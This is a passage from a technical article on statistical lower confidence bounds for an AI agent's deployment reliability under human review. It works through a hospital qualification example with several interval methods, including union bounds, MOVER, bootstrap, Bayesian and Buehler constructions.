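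Three of the interval methods Flor and colleagues tested, including Clopper–Pearson, treated the estimated sensitivity and specificity as known. All three had coverage well below 95%. Clopper–Pearson's exact binomial calculation did not prevent this because it accounted only for error in the survey, not in the validation studies. Two methods that accounted for both sources of error, a Bayesian one and one by Lang and Reiczigel, had coverage close to 95%. Their intervals were wider, but the researchers do not consider this a flaw, since the narrower intervals gave "an impression of certainty that is unwarranted". An older method by Rogan and Gladen also accounted for the validation error, but its coverage was still too low, which Flor and colleagues attribute to its normal approximation. A method therefore needs to include the validation error, but this may not be enough if its approximation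 is poor.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to AI evaluation. A language model marks a large set of answers as correct or incorrect, and people label a smaller calibration set to estimate how often the model is wrong. The variance of the corrected score has one term for the test set and two for the calibration set, one for each kind of judging error. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, confidence intervals based on all three terms contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

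Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, if half the answers are truly correct and the judge has the simulated sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, the 200 calibration labels account for about three-quarters of the variance. A plug-in interval, which treats the judge's error rates as known, would leave out that share and have coverage of about 67%. (This figure is calculated from the formula and is not one of the paper's results.) Lee and colleagues also point out that with an unlimited test set, only the calibration error remains. In one of their examples, getting the interval's length below 0.1 takes about 200 calibration labels, even with unlimited test answers.

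The failure to account for error in an estimated rate carries over from these studies to human review, but the size of the error does not carry over directly. Correcting for an imperfect test or judge means dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which magnifies errors in both the survey and the validation data. Deployment reliability is a weighted average, so an error in a_h affects R only in proportion to the share of cases reviewed.

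### A measured 0.90 and a declared 0.90

Measuring the review rate makes the hospital's claim less secure than assuming it. The bound was 0.826 when the rate was assumed to be 0.90 without any data. This may seem odd, because 18 successes in 20 reviews are surely better than no data.

"If a_h is 0.90, R is at least 0.826" is a conditional claim, so its error rate covers only the accepted cases. If the hospital instead claims that R is at least 0.826 because it measured a_h at 0.90, the claim also depends on the 20 reviews used for that measurement. Repeating this procedure means collecting new reviews as well as new accepted cases. The observed rate would be 0.95 in some repetitions and 0.80 in others, and the error rate has to include this variation.

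The hospital can still use 0.90 as a declared assumption and cite the 18 successes as a reason to think it plausible. The claim then remains conditional, and the calculation needs no allowance for σ_h. Alternatively, the hospital can drop the condition and account for the estimation error, for example by using a lower confidence bound on a_h. The plug-in method drops the condition without accounting for the error. For estimates of severe losses, Chatrath and colleagues similarly want any figure based on a single assumed review rate to be reported as conditional on that rate.

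An observed success rate is not biased upwards, so the plug-in method's estimate of R is right on average. That makes 0.856 a reasonable best estimate, but 0.826 is still not a valid 95% lower bound.

### When the error is negligible

The coverage depends only on the ratio of the two contributions to the error. Call this ratio r = (1 − c)σ_h / (cσ_a). The formula then becomes

coverage ≈ Φ(1.645 / √(1 + r²)).

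If the review contribution is a third of the accepted-case contribution, coverage is about 94%, and few organisations would worry about a shortfall of one percentage point. If the two contributions are equal, coverage is about 88%.

The number of reviews needed to bring r down to a third varies widely with the policy. If a_h is 0.90, GLM-5.2 needs about 22 reviews because its policy routes so few cases, while Sonnet 5 needs about 280, GPT-5.4 about 450 and Kimi-K2.7-Code about 2,500. If a_h were 0.75, each of these numbers would roughly double because the clinicians' results would be more variable. A larger AI test would also raise them, because it would reduce the test's own contribution to the error, which the review error has to stay below.

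In practice the hospital does not know a_h, so it would have to estimate σ_h from the same reviews. This estimate can be badly wrong in a small sample. If all 20 reviews succeed, the formula a_h(1 − a_h)/m gives an estimated variance of zero, as if there were no review error.

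## Replacing the estimate with its lower confidence bound

The hospital's 18 correct results in 20 reviews could partly reflect luck. To allow for this under the conservative rule that Chatrath and colleagues give for separate review data, the hospital would use the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on a_h, which is 0.717, instead of the observed 0.90.

Chatrath and colleagues state the rule but do not apply it, because they assume a value for a_h. They also do not specify a confidence level for the review bound. The level matters because the hospital's claim now depends on two bounds, and either could be wrong.

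### Why the substitution works

Write a_L for the lower bound on the accepted-case success rate, as before, and b for the lower bound on the human-review success rate. With the acceptance share c fixed, the combined bound is

R_L = c·a_L + (1 − c)·b.

Deployment reliability never falls when a_h rises. If a_h goes up by some amount, R goes up by 1 − c times that amount, and 1 − c is never negative. The same is true of a, with weight c. So if a_L ≤ a and b ≤ a_h, then

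c·a_L + (1 − c)·b ≤ c·a + (1 − c)·a_h = R.

The combined bound can therefore exceed the true reliability only if at least one of its parts exceeds the true value it bounds.

The argument holds for any number of reviews and any size of AI test. A hospital with few reviews gets a low b and a weak certificate, but its certificate is as trustworthy as one based on thousands of reviews. Using b also fixes a problem with the plug-in bound, which became less trustworthy as the AI test grew. As the AI test grows without limit, R_L approaches c·a + (1 − c)·b, which still allows for uncertainty in the review success rate. For Sonnet 5 with 18 successes in 20, that limit is about 0.80.

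### Dividing the error between two bounds

Two 95% bounds can each be wrong 5% of the time, so by the union bound they jointly guarantee only 90% confidence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far unvalidated framework for authorising AI systems, gives the general rule that intervals with confidence levels c₁, c₂ and so on all hold together with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the (1 − cᵢ) terms.

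For a 95% guarantee, the hospital has to keep the two error allowances to a total of 5%. The simplest split is 2.5% each, which means using two 97.5% bounds. For Sonnet 5, this lowers a_L from 0.795 to 0.787 and b from 0.717 to 0.683. The combined bound falls from 0.772 to 0.756, below the 0.76 target, so 18 successes in 20 are enough for a 90% guarantee but not for a 95% one.

The 5% allowance need not be split evenly, and giving more of it to the reviews helps slightly here because they are the noisier sample. A 98% bound on the accepted cases and a 97% bound on the reviews give 0.757, and no other split gets Sonnet 5 to 0.76. The hospital has to choose the split before it sees the results, since trying several and keeping the best would add another source of error.

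The union bound holds even if the two errors are related, for example because some patients appear in both datasets. If the samples are independent, the hospital can multiply the two confidence levels instead, but this gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, barely higher than the union bound's 0.90.

### Why actual coverage is usually higher

The combined bound would be wrong in 10% of samples only if it were wrong every time either part was. In practice, one part can be slightly too high while the other is well below its true value, and the sum is still a correct lower bound.

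The normal approximation shows how much this helps. Write s_a = cσ_a and s_h = (1 − c)σ_h for the contributions of the accepted cases and the reviews to the error in R̂. Two 95% bounds subtract 1.645·s_a and 1.645·s_h from the estimate. If the samples are independent, however, the standard error of R̂ is only √(s_a² + s_h²), so

coverage ≈ Φ(1.645·(s_a + s_h) / √(s_a² + s_h²)).

For Sonnet 5 with 20 reviews, the two contributions add up to 0.0359, while the standard error is 0.0255. This gives coverage of about 99%, compared with 85% for the plug-in bound in the same approximation. The fraction in the formula is always between 1 and √2, so using two 95% bounds gives coverage between 95% and 99%. Coverage is highest when the two contributions are equal.

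Exact bounds raise the coverage in this example further, to above 99.5%. If clinicians' true rate is 0.90, the review bound cannot exceed it, because even 20 successes in 20 give a 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound of only 0.861.

Two 95% bounds already give more than 95% coverage overall in this approximation, so whether an organisation needs 97.5% bounds depends on what it wants to claim. The 99% figure assumes that the errors are approximately normal, which is doubtful with 20 reviews, while the 90% figure requires only that each bound has its stated coverage. A hospital that uses two 95% bounds can report 90% as guaranteed and mention the approximate coverage separately. If it has to certify 95% without qualification, it needs the 97.5% bounds.

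### The procedure step by step

1. Set the target Y, the total error allowance and its division between the two bounds. Also fix the number of reviews in advance.
2. Choose the threshold on the development cases and freeze the policy.
3. Count the correct results in the separate reviews and compute b, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on a_h at the chosen level.
4. Apply the frozen policy to the qualification cases. Count the accepted cases and the correct outputs among them, then compute a_L.
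5. Calculate R_L = c·a_L + (1 − c)·b.
6. Qualify the policy only if R_L reaches Y.

The number of reviews belongs in the first step because a hospital that fails with 20 reviews might otherwise add 10 more, recalculate, and repeat until it passes. Each recalculation is another chance for lucky results to push b too high, and an ordinary 97.5% bound accounts for only one calculation. Step 3 also assumes that the reviews are independent and measure the success rate that will apply in deployment.

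### How many reviews are enough

The next table gives the lower bounds for hypothetical review records with an observed success rate of 90%. The last two columns combine these bounds with Sonnet 5's 221 correct outputs in 264 accepted cases.

| Correct reviews | 95% bound on a_h | 97.5% bound on a_h | Sonnet 5's R_L, both parts at 95% | Sonnet 5's R_L, both parts at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.606 | 0.555 | 0.739 | 0.718 |
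| 18 of 20 | 0.717 | 0.683 | 0.772 | 0.756 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.801 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.836 | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.798 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.806 |

Sonnet 5 misses the 0.76 target in both columns with 9 of 10 reviews correct, and passes in both with 45 of 50. For a 95% guarantee, 27 correct out of 30 would be enough, giving a combined bound of 0.771. Going from 10 reviews to 50 raises the stricter combined bound by 0.067, but going from 50 to 200 raises it by only 0.020. At this observed rate, the stricter bound cannot pass 0.820 however many reviews the hospital collects, because the uncertainty about the accepted cases remains.

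Sonnet 5 is an easy case because its break-even review rate is low. MiniMax-M3, which had 189 correct outputs in 248 accepted cases, has a break-even rate of 0.851 when a_L is a 95% bound. If clinicians succeed in 90% of the observed reviews, it takes about 160 reviews for the 95% bound on a_h to reach 0.851. With both bounds at 97.5%, the break-even rate rises to 0.869 and the number of reviews to about 470.

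These numbers hold if clinicians score exactly 90%, which a hospital planning its reviews cannot count on. Even if the true rate is 0.90, a hospital that collects 160 reviews will see at least 144 successes only a little more than half the time. If MiniMax's accepted cases stay as they were in the study, doubling the number of reviews raises the chance of passing to about 80%.

GPT-5.6-Luna had 158 correct outputs in 219 accepted cases and needs about 2,800 reviews when each bound has 95% confidence. At 97.5% each, its break-even rate is 0.905, so no number of reviews with an observed rate of 90% would be enough. The large requirement comes partly from the small AI test. If the researchers had qualified the same policy on 1,500 cases instead of 375 and found the same rates, the break-even rate at 95% would have been about 0.851, and 160 reviews would have been enough. Running an agent on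 1,125 more audits and scoring the results is probably cheaper than 2,640 more clinician reviews, but the hospital would have to plan the larger test before seeing any qualification results.

### The acceptance share is an estimate too

So far c has been a fixed number, but another sample of 375 patients would have given a somewhat different share of accepted cases. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this variation in their stated method but not in the worked computation in their appendix.

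The size of the omitted error follows from the variance of the case-level values (1 or 0 for an accepted case, a_h for a routed one), which is

c·a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)·(a − a_h)².

The first term comes from successes and failures among accepted cases, and the appendix calculation includes it. The second comes from variation in how many cases take each route. This second term is zero if the agent and the reviewers are equally good, because routing then doesn't affect reliability.

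For Sonnet 5, with a_h declared at 0.90, the first term is 0.0960 and the second is 0.0008. Including the second term would widen the 95% margin by about 0.0001. For GPT-5.6-Luna, whose accepted-case success rate is 0.18 below the assumed review rate, it would widen the margin by about 0.0009. That is a noticeable part of the policy's 0.004 surplus over the target, but the policy would still qualify.

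Replacing a_h with a lower bound can widen the gap between the two routes. When b is 0.683, the gap for Sonnet 5 is 0.154 instead of 0.063, and the omitted part of a 97.5% margin is about 0.0008, which is still small compared with the uncertainty from 20 reviews.

The omission therefore has little practical effect in these examples, but the calculation in the appendix strictly gives a 95% bound on the reliability the deployment would have if it always accepted the observed share of cases. A hospital that wants a guarantee for the whole population of cases can treat c as a third estimated quantity with its own confidence bound. With a_h declared at 0.90, Sonnet 5's accepted outputs are less reliable than reviewed ones. Accepting more cases therefore lowers R, so the conservative choice is the upper bound on c, which is 0.750 at 97.5%. Combined with the 97.5% lower bound on a, it gives 0.750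 × 0.787 + 0.250 × 0.90 = 0.815, which is 0.011 below the published 0.826. This bound is safe, but the reduction is much larger than the omission's effect of about 0.0001.

### Bounding the case-level values directly

A bound on the mean of the case-level values also accounts for the acceptance share, because each case's value reflects the route it took. Chatrath and colleagues accept any method that is valid for bounded quantities, provided the evaluator has specified it in advance.

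The simplest method is Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent values between 0 and 1. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) gives the two-sided margin as √(log(2/α) / 2n), and the one-sided version replaces the 2 inside the logarithm with 1. For N = 375 and α = 0.05, the margin is

√(ln(20) / 750) = 0.063.

Sonnet 5's lower bound becomes 0.856 − 0.063 = 0.793. The margin is about twice the original gap of 0.030 between the estimate and the bound. As *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* explains, the interval is wider because its finite-sample guarantee doesn't use any information about the distribution. The margin is 0.063 for every system, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 375 case values are all 0.90. Applying this bound to all 16 systems at the 0.76 target would reduce the number that qualify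 from 15 to 13, because MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6-Luna would fall short.

Hoeffding also proved a sharper inequality in 1963, which appears in *Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2008). It accounts for how little values between 0 and 1 can vary when their mean is close to 0 or 1. Solving it for the smallest mean compatible with Sonnet 5's estimate gives a lower bound of about 0.808. MiniMax-M3's lower bound would be about 0.756, still narrowly below the target.

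Other methods use more of the sample than its mean. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) includes a proof that a bound by Anderson is never looser than the simple Hoeffding bound and is strictly tighter at any usual confidence level. The proof assumes that all values come from the same distribution, which Hoeffding's inequality does not require.

A newer family of methods constructs confidence sets through betting. To test whether the true mean could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on successive case values at odds that are fair if the mean is m. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rejects every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the confidence set. According to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*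 (2020), intervals of this type can always match or beat Hoeffding's once n is at least 40·log(2/α). At α = 0.05 that is 148 cases, so a qualification set of 375 is large enough.

Hoeffding's interval corresponds to a gambler who keeps making the same kind of bet. *STaR-Bets* (2025) points out that this gambler may reach the required wealth, continue betting and lose it again. The improved strategy recalculates each bet from the wealth still needed and the number of cases left, and it is never worse than the original.

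Sonnet 5's case values have a further feature that a general method ignores, namely that they can only be 0, 0.90 or 1. Learned-Miller and Bissias (2026), in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean*, study lower bounds for exactly this situation, where the possible values are known but their probabilities are not. Their starting point is a construction that Buehler published in 1957:

1. Rank every possible sample from weakest to strongest before seeing the data. With 375 cases and three values, there are 70,876 possible sets of counts.
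2. Take the observed sample together with every sample ranked above it.
3. Consider all the probability distributions that would produce a result in this group more than 5% of the time.
4. Use the smallest mean among those distributions as the lower bound.

When the only possible values are 0 and 1 and samples are ranked by their number of successes, this gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. With three values, the result depends on the ranking. Learned-Miller and Bissias prove that, except in trivial cases, no valid bound is best for every sample. The evaluator therefore has to choose a ranking in advance and accept that another would give a better bound for some samples.

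Ranking samples by their mean is a natural choice, and for Sonnet 5 it gives a bound of at most about 0.823, because step 3 also includes distributions in which no case goes to review. For these distributions, the calculation reduces to Clopper–Pearson with 321 successes in 375. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a similar search to certify that small changes to an input will not alter a classifier's answer. It makes the computation manageable by reducing many classes to three categories.

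| Method for Sonnet 5, with a_h declared at 0.90 | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson on accepted cases, share fixed | 0.826 |
| Buehler's construction, samples ranked by mean | at most 0.823 |
| Separate 97.5% bounds on a and c | 0.815 |
| Hoeffding's sharper inequality | 0.808 |
| Hoeffding's simple inequality | 0.793 |

The hospital can combine any of these with an estimated review rate. Because the reviews are separate from the qualification cases, it can compute b first and then treat it as a fixed number. Each routed case counts as b, so the mean of the case values is c·a + (1 − c)·b, which is at most R as long as b is correct. The hospital then bounds this mean at 97.5% confidence. With the simple Hoeffding margin, 0.070 at that level, Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify with 45 correct reviews in 50 but would still qualify with 90 in 100.

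### Using the review bound to choose the threshold

A hospital uses a_h both to choose the threshold and to compute the final bound, so it might worry that using the same reviews for both would invalidate the result, as choosing a threshold on the qualification cases would.

If a_h is the same for every policy, the hospital can safely use the reviews both to compute the review bound b and to choose the threshold. The bound then applies to a single number, and whether b is above or below that number does not depend on the threshold chosen. The accepted-case bound also remains valid, because the qualification cases played no part in the choice. The two error probabilities therefore still add up to at most 5%. The reviews must not include any qualification cases, because their outcomes could then influence the choice.

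By the same reasoning, one set of reviews can be used for several systems. For joint 95% confidence in the claims about all 16, the hospital could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the review bound, which is counted only once, and divide the other 2.5% among the 16 accepted-case bounds. Chatrath and colleagues make no such joint claim. Each of their qualifications applies to one policy and one target, and they note that simultaneous claims need a method designed for that purpose.

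This use of b is valid, but it can be a poor way to choose a threshold. With READY's development margin, a policy for the 0.76 target has to reach an estimated 0.81. If the hospital enters 0.717 for a_h, the published results for Sonnet 5 imply that no threshold reaches 0.81, and sending every case to review would give only 0.717. The hospital would have no policy to test, even though the frozen policy in the study passes with the same reviews and two 95% bounds. With 90 successes in 100, b would be at least 0.82, which is above the required 0.81, and the hospital would need to send between 29.6% and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's cases to review.

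The hospital can choose the threshold using any value of a_h, including the plain estimate of 0.90, because an over-optimistic choice will tend to fail at qualification. It needs the lower bound, b, only in the final calculation.

The argument fails if a_h changes with the threshold. Suppose clinicians succeed on 95% of audits where the agent's confidence was between 70% and 85%, and on 75% of those where it was lower, with equal numbers of audits in each group. A policy with an 85% threshold routes both groups to clinicians, so its a_h is 0.85. A policy with a 70% threshold routes only the harder group, so its a_h is 0.75. If the hospital reviewed 1,000 audits under the first policy and got 850 right, the 95% lower bound would be about 0.83. That bound is valid for the first policy but well above the second policy's a_h, and collecting more reviews of the same mixture would not correct it.

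If the hospital recorded the agent's confidence for each reviewed case, it could compute a separate bound for each threshold, using only the reviews of cases that the threshold would route. If it then picked the threshold with the most favourable bound, it would have to adjust that bound, because the choice would favour thresholds whose reviews happened to go well. It could do this by dividing the 2.5% allowance among the thresholds. With 30 thresholds, this would lower the bound for 90 successes in 100 from 0.824 to about 0.773. A simpler solution is to choose the threshold using one set of reviews and compute the bound from another.

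### Which bound to use for other quantities

The substitution follows a general rule for claims that a value is at least a certain size, which is to use the lower bound for each quantity that increases the value and the upper bound for each quantity that decreases it. Srivastava applies this rule to safeguard tests, using the upper bound for failure rates and the lower bound for success rates.

A cautious estimate of a ratio uses an upper confidence bound for one quantity and a lower bound for the other. In an invented example, Srivastava compares how often an AI failure leads to harm with and without a safeguard. Harm follows 12 of 40 failures without it and 1 of 80 with it, so the observed rate with the safeguard is about 4% of the rate without it. Dividing the upper bound for the rate with the safeguard by the lower bound for the rate without it gives 41%. The safeguard still appears to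 reduce harm, but the evidence supports a much weaker claim about how much.

Which bound is cautious can also depend on the claim. For Sonnet 5's reliability with a_h at 0.90, the cautious value of the acceptance share c was its upper bound. A hospital planning how many clinicians to employ would use the lower bound, because fewer acceptances mean more reviews. At 95% confidence, that bound corresponds to sending 33.7% of cases to review, compared with the observed 29.6%.

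Which end of a range gives the lower reliability sometimes depends on another unknown quantity. Accepting more cases lowers reliability if reviewers do better than the agent's accepted outputs, and raises it if they do worse. With 18 successes in 20 reviews, b is 0.683 and a_L is 0.787, so the lower end of the range for c now gives the smaller R_L, even though the reviewers' estimated success rate is still higher than the agent's. The hospital then needs to calculate R_L at both ends of a two-sided interval for c, and should report the smaller result.

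A quantity that appears more than once must have the same value each time. The reliability formula contains both c and 1 − c. If the hospital entered separate 97.5% lower bounds for them, 0.655 and 0.250, the shares would add up to only 0.905, as if nearly a tenth of the cases were neither accepted nor reviewed. The resulting lower bound would be valid but lower than necessary.

Srivastava gives a more extreme example with invented figures, in which a monitoring policy prevents part of the loss from AI failures over 100,000 sessions. The loss without monitoring is between 0.01 and 0.12 per session, and monitoring prevents between 25.2% and 57.6% of it. Multiplying these ranges puts the avoided loss between 252 and 6,912. Bounding the losses with and without monitoring separately and then subtracting gives a range from −7,976 to 11,576, because the calculation combines a high underlying loss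 in one term with a low one in the other. The wider range includes negative values, so it leaves open whether monitoring helps, although the policy prevents at least a quarter of the loss under every combination of the assumptions.

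## Propagating both uncertainties jointly

With 18 correct reviews in 20, two 97.5% bounds gave Sonnet 5 a combined bound of 0.756, just short of the 0.76 target. Reliability would be that low if accepted outputs were correct only 78.7% of the time and clinicians succeeded on only 68.3% of routed cases. At either rate, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. If the samples are independent, both results would occur together with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. A 95% bound only has to account for results with a 1 in 20 chance, so the hospital is guarding against a much less likely coincidence than its standard requires.

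A joint method uses both datasets to compute a single bound on R. For Sonnet 5, several such methods give bounds between 0.794 and 0.814 from the same counts, all above the target. The methods differ mainly in what they guarantee and how they behave when reviews are few. The calculations below keep the acceptance share c at 0.704 and, like the simple substitution, assume that the reviewed cases are representative of those the policy routes.

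### The delta method

The delta method weights each estimate's standard error by the derivative of R with respect to that rate. Because R is a weighted sum, the derivatives are simply c and 1 − c, so the method gives the standard error of R̂ derived earlier, and the lower bound is

L = R̂ − 1.645·√(c²σ_a² + (1 − c)²σ_h²).

For Sonnet 5 this is 0.856 − 1.645 × 0.0255 = 0.814.

The delta method's weak point is its estimate of σ_h, which falls to zero if all 20 reviews succeed. The allowance for error is then smallest when the sample most overstates the review success rate. With all 20 successes, the bound rises to about 0.859, which is above the true reliability of 0.856 if the true rates are 0.837 and 0.90. At those true rates, the delta method's coverage, calculated from binomial probabilities, is about 90%, barely better than the 88% found for the plug-in bound.

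A common fix is to add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts. Lee and colleagues do this in their interval for AI judges, adding one of each to both groups of calibration labels and slightly more to the test set. A similar adjustment here lowers Sonnet 5's bound to 0.798 and raises coverage above 98% at the same true rates. It keeps σ_h above zero but does not guarantee 95% coverage for every pair of rates.

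### Joint bootstrap resampling

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The analyst randomly draws 264 outcomes from the accepted cases and 20 from the reviews, both with replacement, and computes R from the two samples. After several thousand rounds, the lower bound is the 5th percentile of the simulated values, which is about 0.812 for Sonnet 5. It is slightly lower than the delta method's bound because a success rate near 0.90 can fall further than it can rise.

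The main advantage of resampling is that the analyst can draw whatever unit the data consist of. If several cases come from one patient, the analyst draws whole patients, which also keeps together the accepted cases and reviews of any patient who appears in both datasets. In the READY study, however, resampling whole scenarios would leave only 25 units to draw from. Chatrath and colleagues also recommend resampling for policies whose reliability does not split neatly into an accepted part and a reviewed part.

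The bootstrap can't produce an outcome that is missing from the data. If all 20 reviews succeeded, every resample also has a success rate of 1, no matter how many rounds are run, so the simulated reviewers never fail. Like the delta method, the bootstrap has approximately the right coverage in large samples but no coverage guarantee in small ones.

### Combining separate interval limits

The method of variance estimates recovery, or MOVER, starts from the same ingredients as the simple substitution. With the two lower bounds, a_L and b, both computed at 95%, the combined bound is

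L = R̂ − √([c(â − a_L)]² + [(1 − c)(â_h − b)]²).

For Sonnet 5, the weighted distances from the estimates to their limits are 0.030 for the accepted cases and 0.054 for the reviews. The simple substitution subtracts their sum, 0.084, which gives a lower limit of 0.772. MOVER subtracts the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.062, which gives a lower limit of 0.794.

The distance from each estimate to its limit is roughly 1.645 standard errors, so dividing that distance by 1.645 recovers the standard error. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, and the 1.645 then cancels out of the final formula. An analyst can therefore apply MOVER to two published estimates and their limits without the underlying data.

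MOVER also works much better when every review succeeds. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 20 successes in 20 is 0.861, so the method still subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the review success rate. At the true rates used above, its coverage is about 99%. However, there is no general proof that its coverage reaches 95%. The formula also needs an extra term if the two errors are correlated.

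### A Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each rate, which describes how plausible different values are before seeing the data. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, 221 successes in 264 give a Beta distribution with parameters 222 and 44. The reviews give a Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 3. The analyst draws many pairs of rates from these distributions, computes R for each pair, and finds the value that 5% of the results fall below, which is about 0.796 for Sonnet 5.

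Given the prior and the model, there is a 95% probability that R is above 0.796. A confidence bound does not support this kind of statement, but the hospital now has to defend its prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds only half a success and half a failure to each dataset and gives a bound of about 0.803. The hospital could also start from the uniform prior and add ten imaginary reviews, nine of them successful. These reviews are effectively a declared assumption, and they give a bound of about 0.806.

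The calculation also assumes that the two rates are independent in the prior. A hospital that expects an agent and its clinicians to struggle on the same cases would need a joint prior for both. Flor and colleagues found in simulations that Bayesian intervals can have good coverage, but the coverage depends on the true rates and the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the dependence on the prior by using the least favourable one that fits a few stated beliefs.

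### Buehler's exact construction

Buehler's 1957 construction, which the previous section used to bound the case-level values, can also combine two datasets. Buehler developed it for the product of two binomial success rates. The lower limit is the smallest reliability among all pairs of true rates that are compatible with the data. A pair is compatible if it would produce a result ranked at least as high as the observed one with probability greater than the error allowance.

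The coverage guarantee holds because the smallest reliability among compatible pairs can exceed the true reliability only if the true pair is incompatible. The true pair is incompatible only when the observed result is so lucky that it and all results ranked above it have a combined probability within the error allowance. With a 5% allowance, this happens in at most 5% of samples.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) illustrates the gain with a machine that works only if both of its components work. The first component passes all six of its tests, and the second passes all eight. The aim is to find a 90% lower confidence limit on the machine's reliability, R = r₁r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the components' reliabilities.

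The union bound uses a 95% lower limit for each component. A component with reliability r passes six tests in a row with probability r⁶, so the first limit is 0.05^(1/6) = 0.607. The second component passed eight tests, so its limit is 0.05^(1/8) = 0.688. The combined limit is their product, 0.417 (0.41738 before rounding).

In Buehler's construction, a perfect record is the best possible result, so nothing is ranked above it. Its probability is r₁⁶r₂⁸. Since r₂ is at most 1, r₂⁸ is at most r₂⁶, and therefore

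r₁⁶r₂⁸ ≤ (r₁r₂)⁶ = R⁶.

If R⁶ is below 0.1, no pair of components with that R has more than a 10% chance of producing the perfect record. The smallest R not ruled out is therefore 0.1^(1/6) ≈ 0.681, reached when the second component is perfect and the first has reliability 0.681. All the unreliability is in the first component because it had fewer tests. At the pair behind the union-bound limit, a perfect record would have a probability of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

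Both limits have at least 90% coverage, but Buehler's is 63% higher. Li restates the known result that, for a given ranking, Buehler's is the highest of the valid limits that depend only on a result's rank and never fall as the rank improves.

### The weighted sum with no failures

The same reasoning applies to a deployment. As an illustration, suppose that all 264 accepted outputs and all 20 reviewed cases were correct. These are invented results, with the share still fixed at 0.704. The probability of this perfect record is a²⁶⁴·a_h²⁰, so the exact 95% limit is the smallest value of

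0.704·a + 0.296·a_h, subject to a²⁶⁴·a_h²⁰ ≥ 0.05.

The question is which rate can pull R down furthest before the perfect record becomes too unlikely. Lowering a_h by 1% multiplies the probability by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and costs R about 0.003. Lowering a by 1% costs R about 0.007 but multiplies the probability by 0.99²⁶⁴, or about 0.07. For the same loss of probability, a lower a_h therefore does much more damage. The worst case puts the whole shortfall on the reviewers, with a = 1 and a_h = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861, so the limit is

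0.704 + 0.296 × 0.861 = 0.959.

Putting the whole shortfall on the agent would give 0.992, which is why it is not the worst case.

The 97.5% bounds are 0.025^(1/264) = 0.986 for the accepted cases and 0.025^(1/20) = 0.832 for the reviews. Their weighted sum is 0.940, which is 0.019 below the exact limit. About half of this difference comes from the stricter confidence level for the reviews, and the other half from also subtracting an allowance for the accepted cases.

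The gain is much smaller than in Li's example, where neither component had many tests and the reliabilities were multiplied together. Here the 264 accepted cases contribute little uncertainty. MOVER and the Bayesian calculation with uniform priors both give about 0.958, close to the exact limit. The delta method and the bootstrap both give 1.000, which would certify the deployment as perfect based on 20 reviews.

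### Certifying a limit when the optimisation is hard

When the data include failures, many other results rank above the observed one, and there is usually no simple formula for the worst pair of rates, so a computer has to search for it. The search may miss a pair with lower reliability than any it has found. Reporting the lowest value found can then overstate the limit, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

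Li shows the effect with the same two components. If each had a reliability of 0.85, they would produce the perfect record 10.3% of the time, so this pair of values is compatible with the record. It gives the machine a reliability of 0.7225. Suppose an analyst stopped at this pair and reported 0.7225 as a 90% lower confidence limit. If the true reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, the machine's reliability would be 0.72, which is below the reported limit. Components with those reliabilities pass all their tests 11.3% of the time, so the limit's coverage would be at most 88.7%.

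Li's solution is to keep a second number that can only be too low. For two components, the procedure works on a square containing every possible pair of reliabilities:

1. Divide the square into rectangular cells. Within a cell, R is lowest at the corner where both component reliabilities are lowest, and the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one is highest at the opposite corner.
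2. Discard a cell if even this highest probability is below the error allowance, since no pair in it is compatible with the data.
3. Discard a cell if its lowest R is no lower than the R of a compatible pair already found, since it can't improve on that pair.
4. Cut the remaining cell with the lowest R in half, and repeat.

At any stage, the reported limit is the lowest R in any remaining cell, or the lowest R found at a compatible pair if that is smaller. It starts at zero and rises towards the ideal limit without passing it. The analyst can therefore stop at any time, or choose the best of several runs, without losing the coverage guarantee, though stopping early makes the limit lower.

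For the perfect record, Li's program took 184 cuts and about 6 milliseconds to place the ideal limit between 0.68128 and 0.68130. For a harder example, with four successes in six tests and seven in eight, it took 2,904 cuts and 0.28 seconds. The certified limit there was 0.315, more than twice the union-bound limit of 0.144. Adding random searches for low-reliability pairs made the calculation slower without reducing the number of cuts in any of the four test problems.

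Li also checked coverage by running the program on all 63 possible results of the six-and-eight-test design. The 90% limit had 94.1% coverage for components with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. It had 100% coverage for two pairs with higher reliabilities, because the machine's true reliability in those cases was above 0.681, the highest limit this design can give. An exact method can therefore still be conservative. Li's implementation handles only one or two binomial components, and the computation needed to add more is the main unsolved problem.

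Sonnet 5's counts, 221 correct outputs in 264 and 18 correct reviews in 20, fit the two-component version. If the hospital ranks results by estimated reliability, an approximate search gives a 95% limit of about 0.798. Because this limit comes from an ordinary search, it has the weakness Li describes, and the hospital would have to certify it before using it in a claim.

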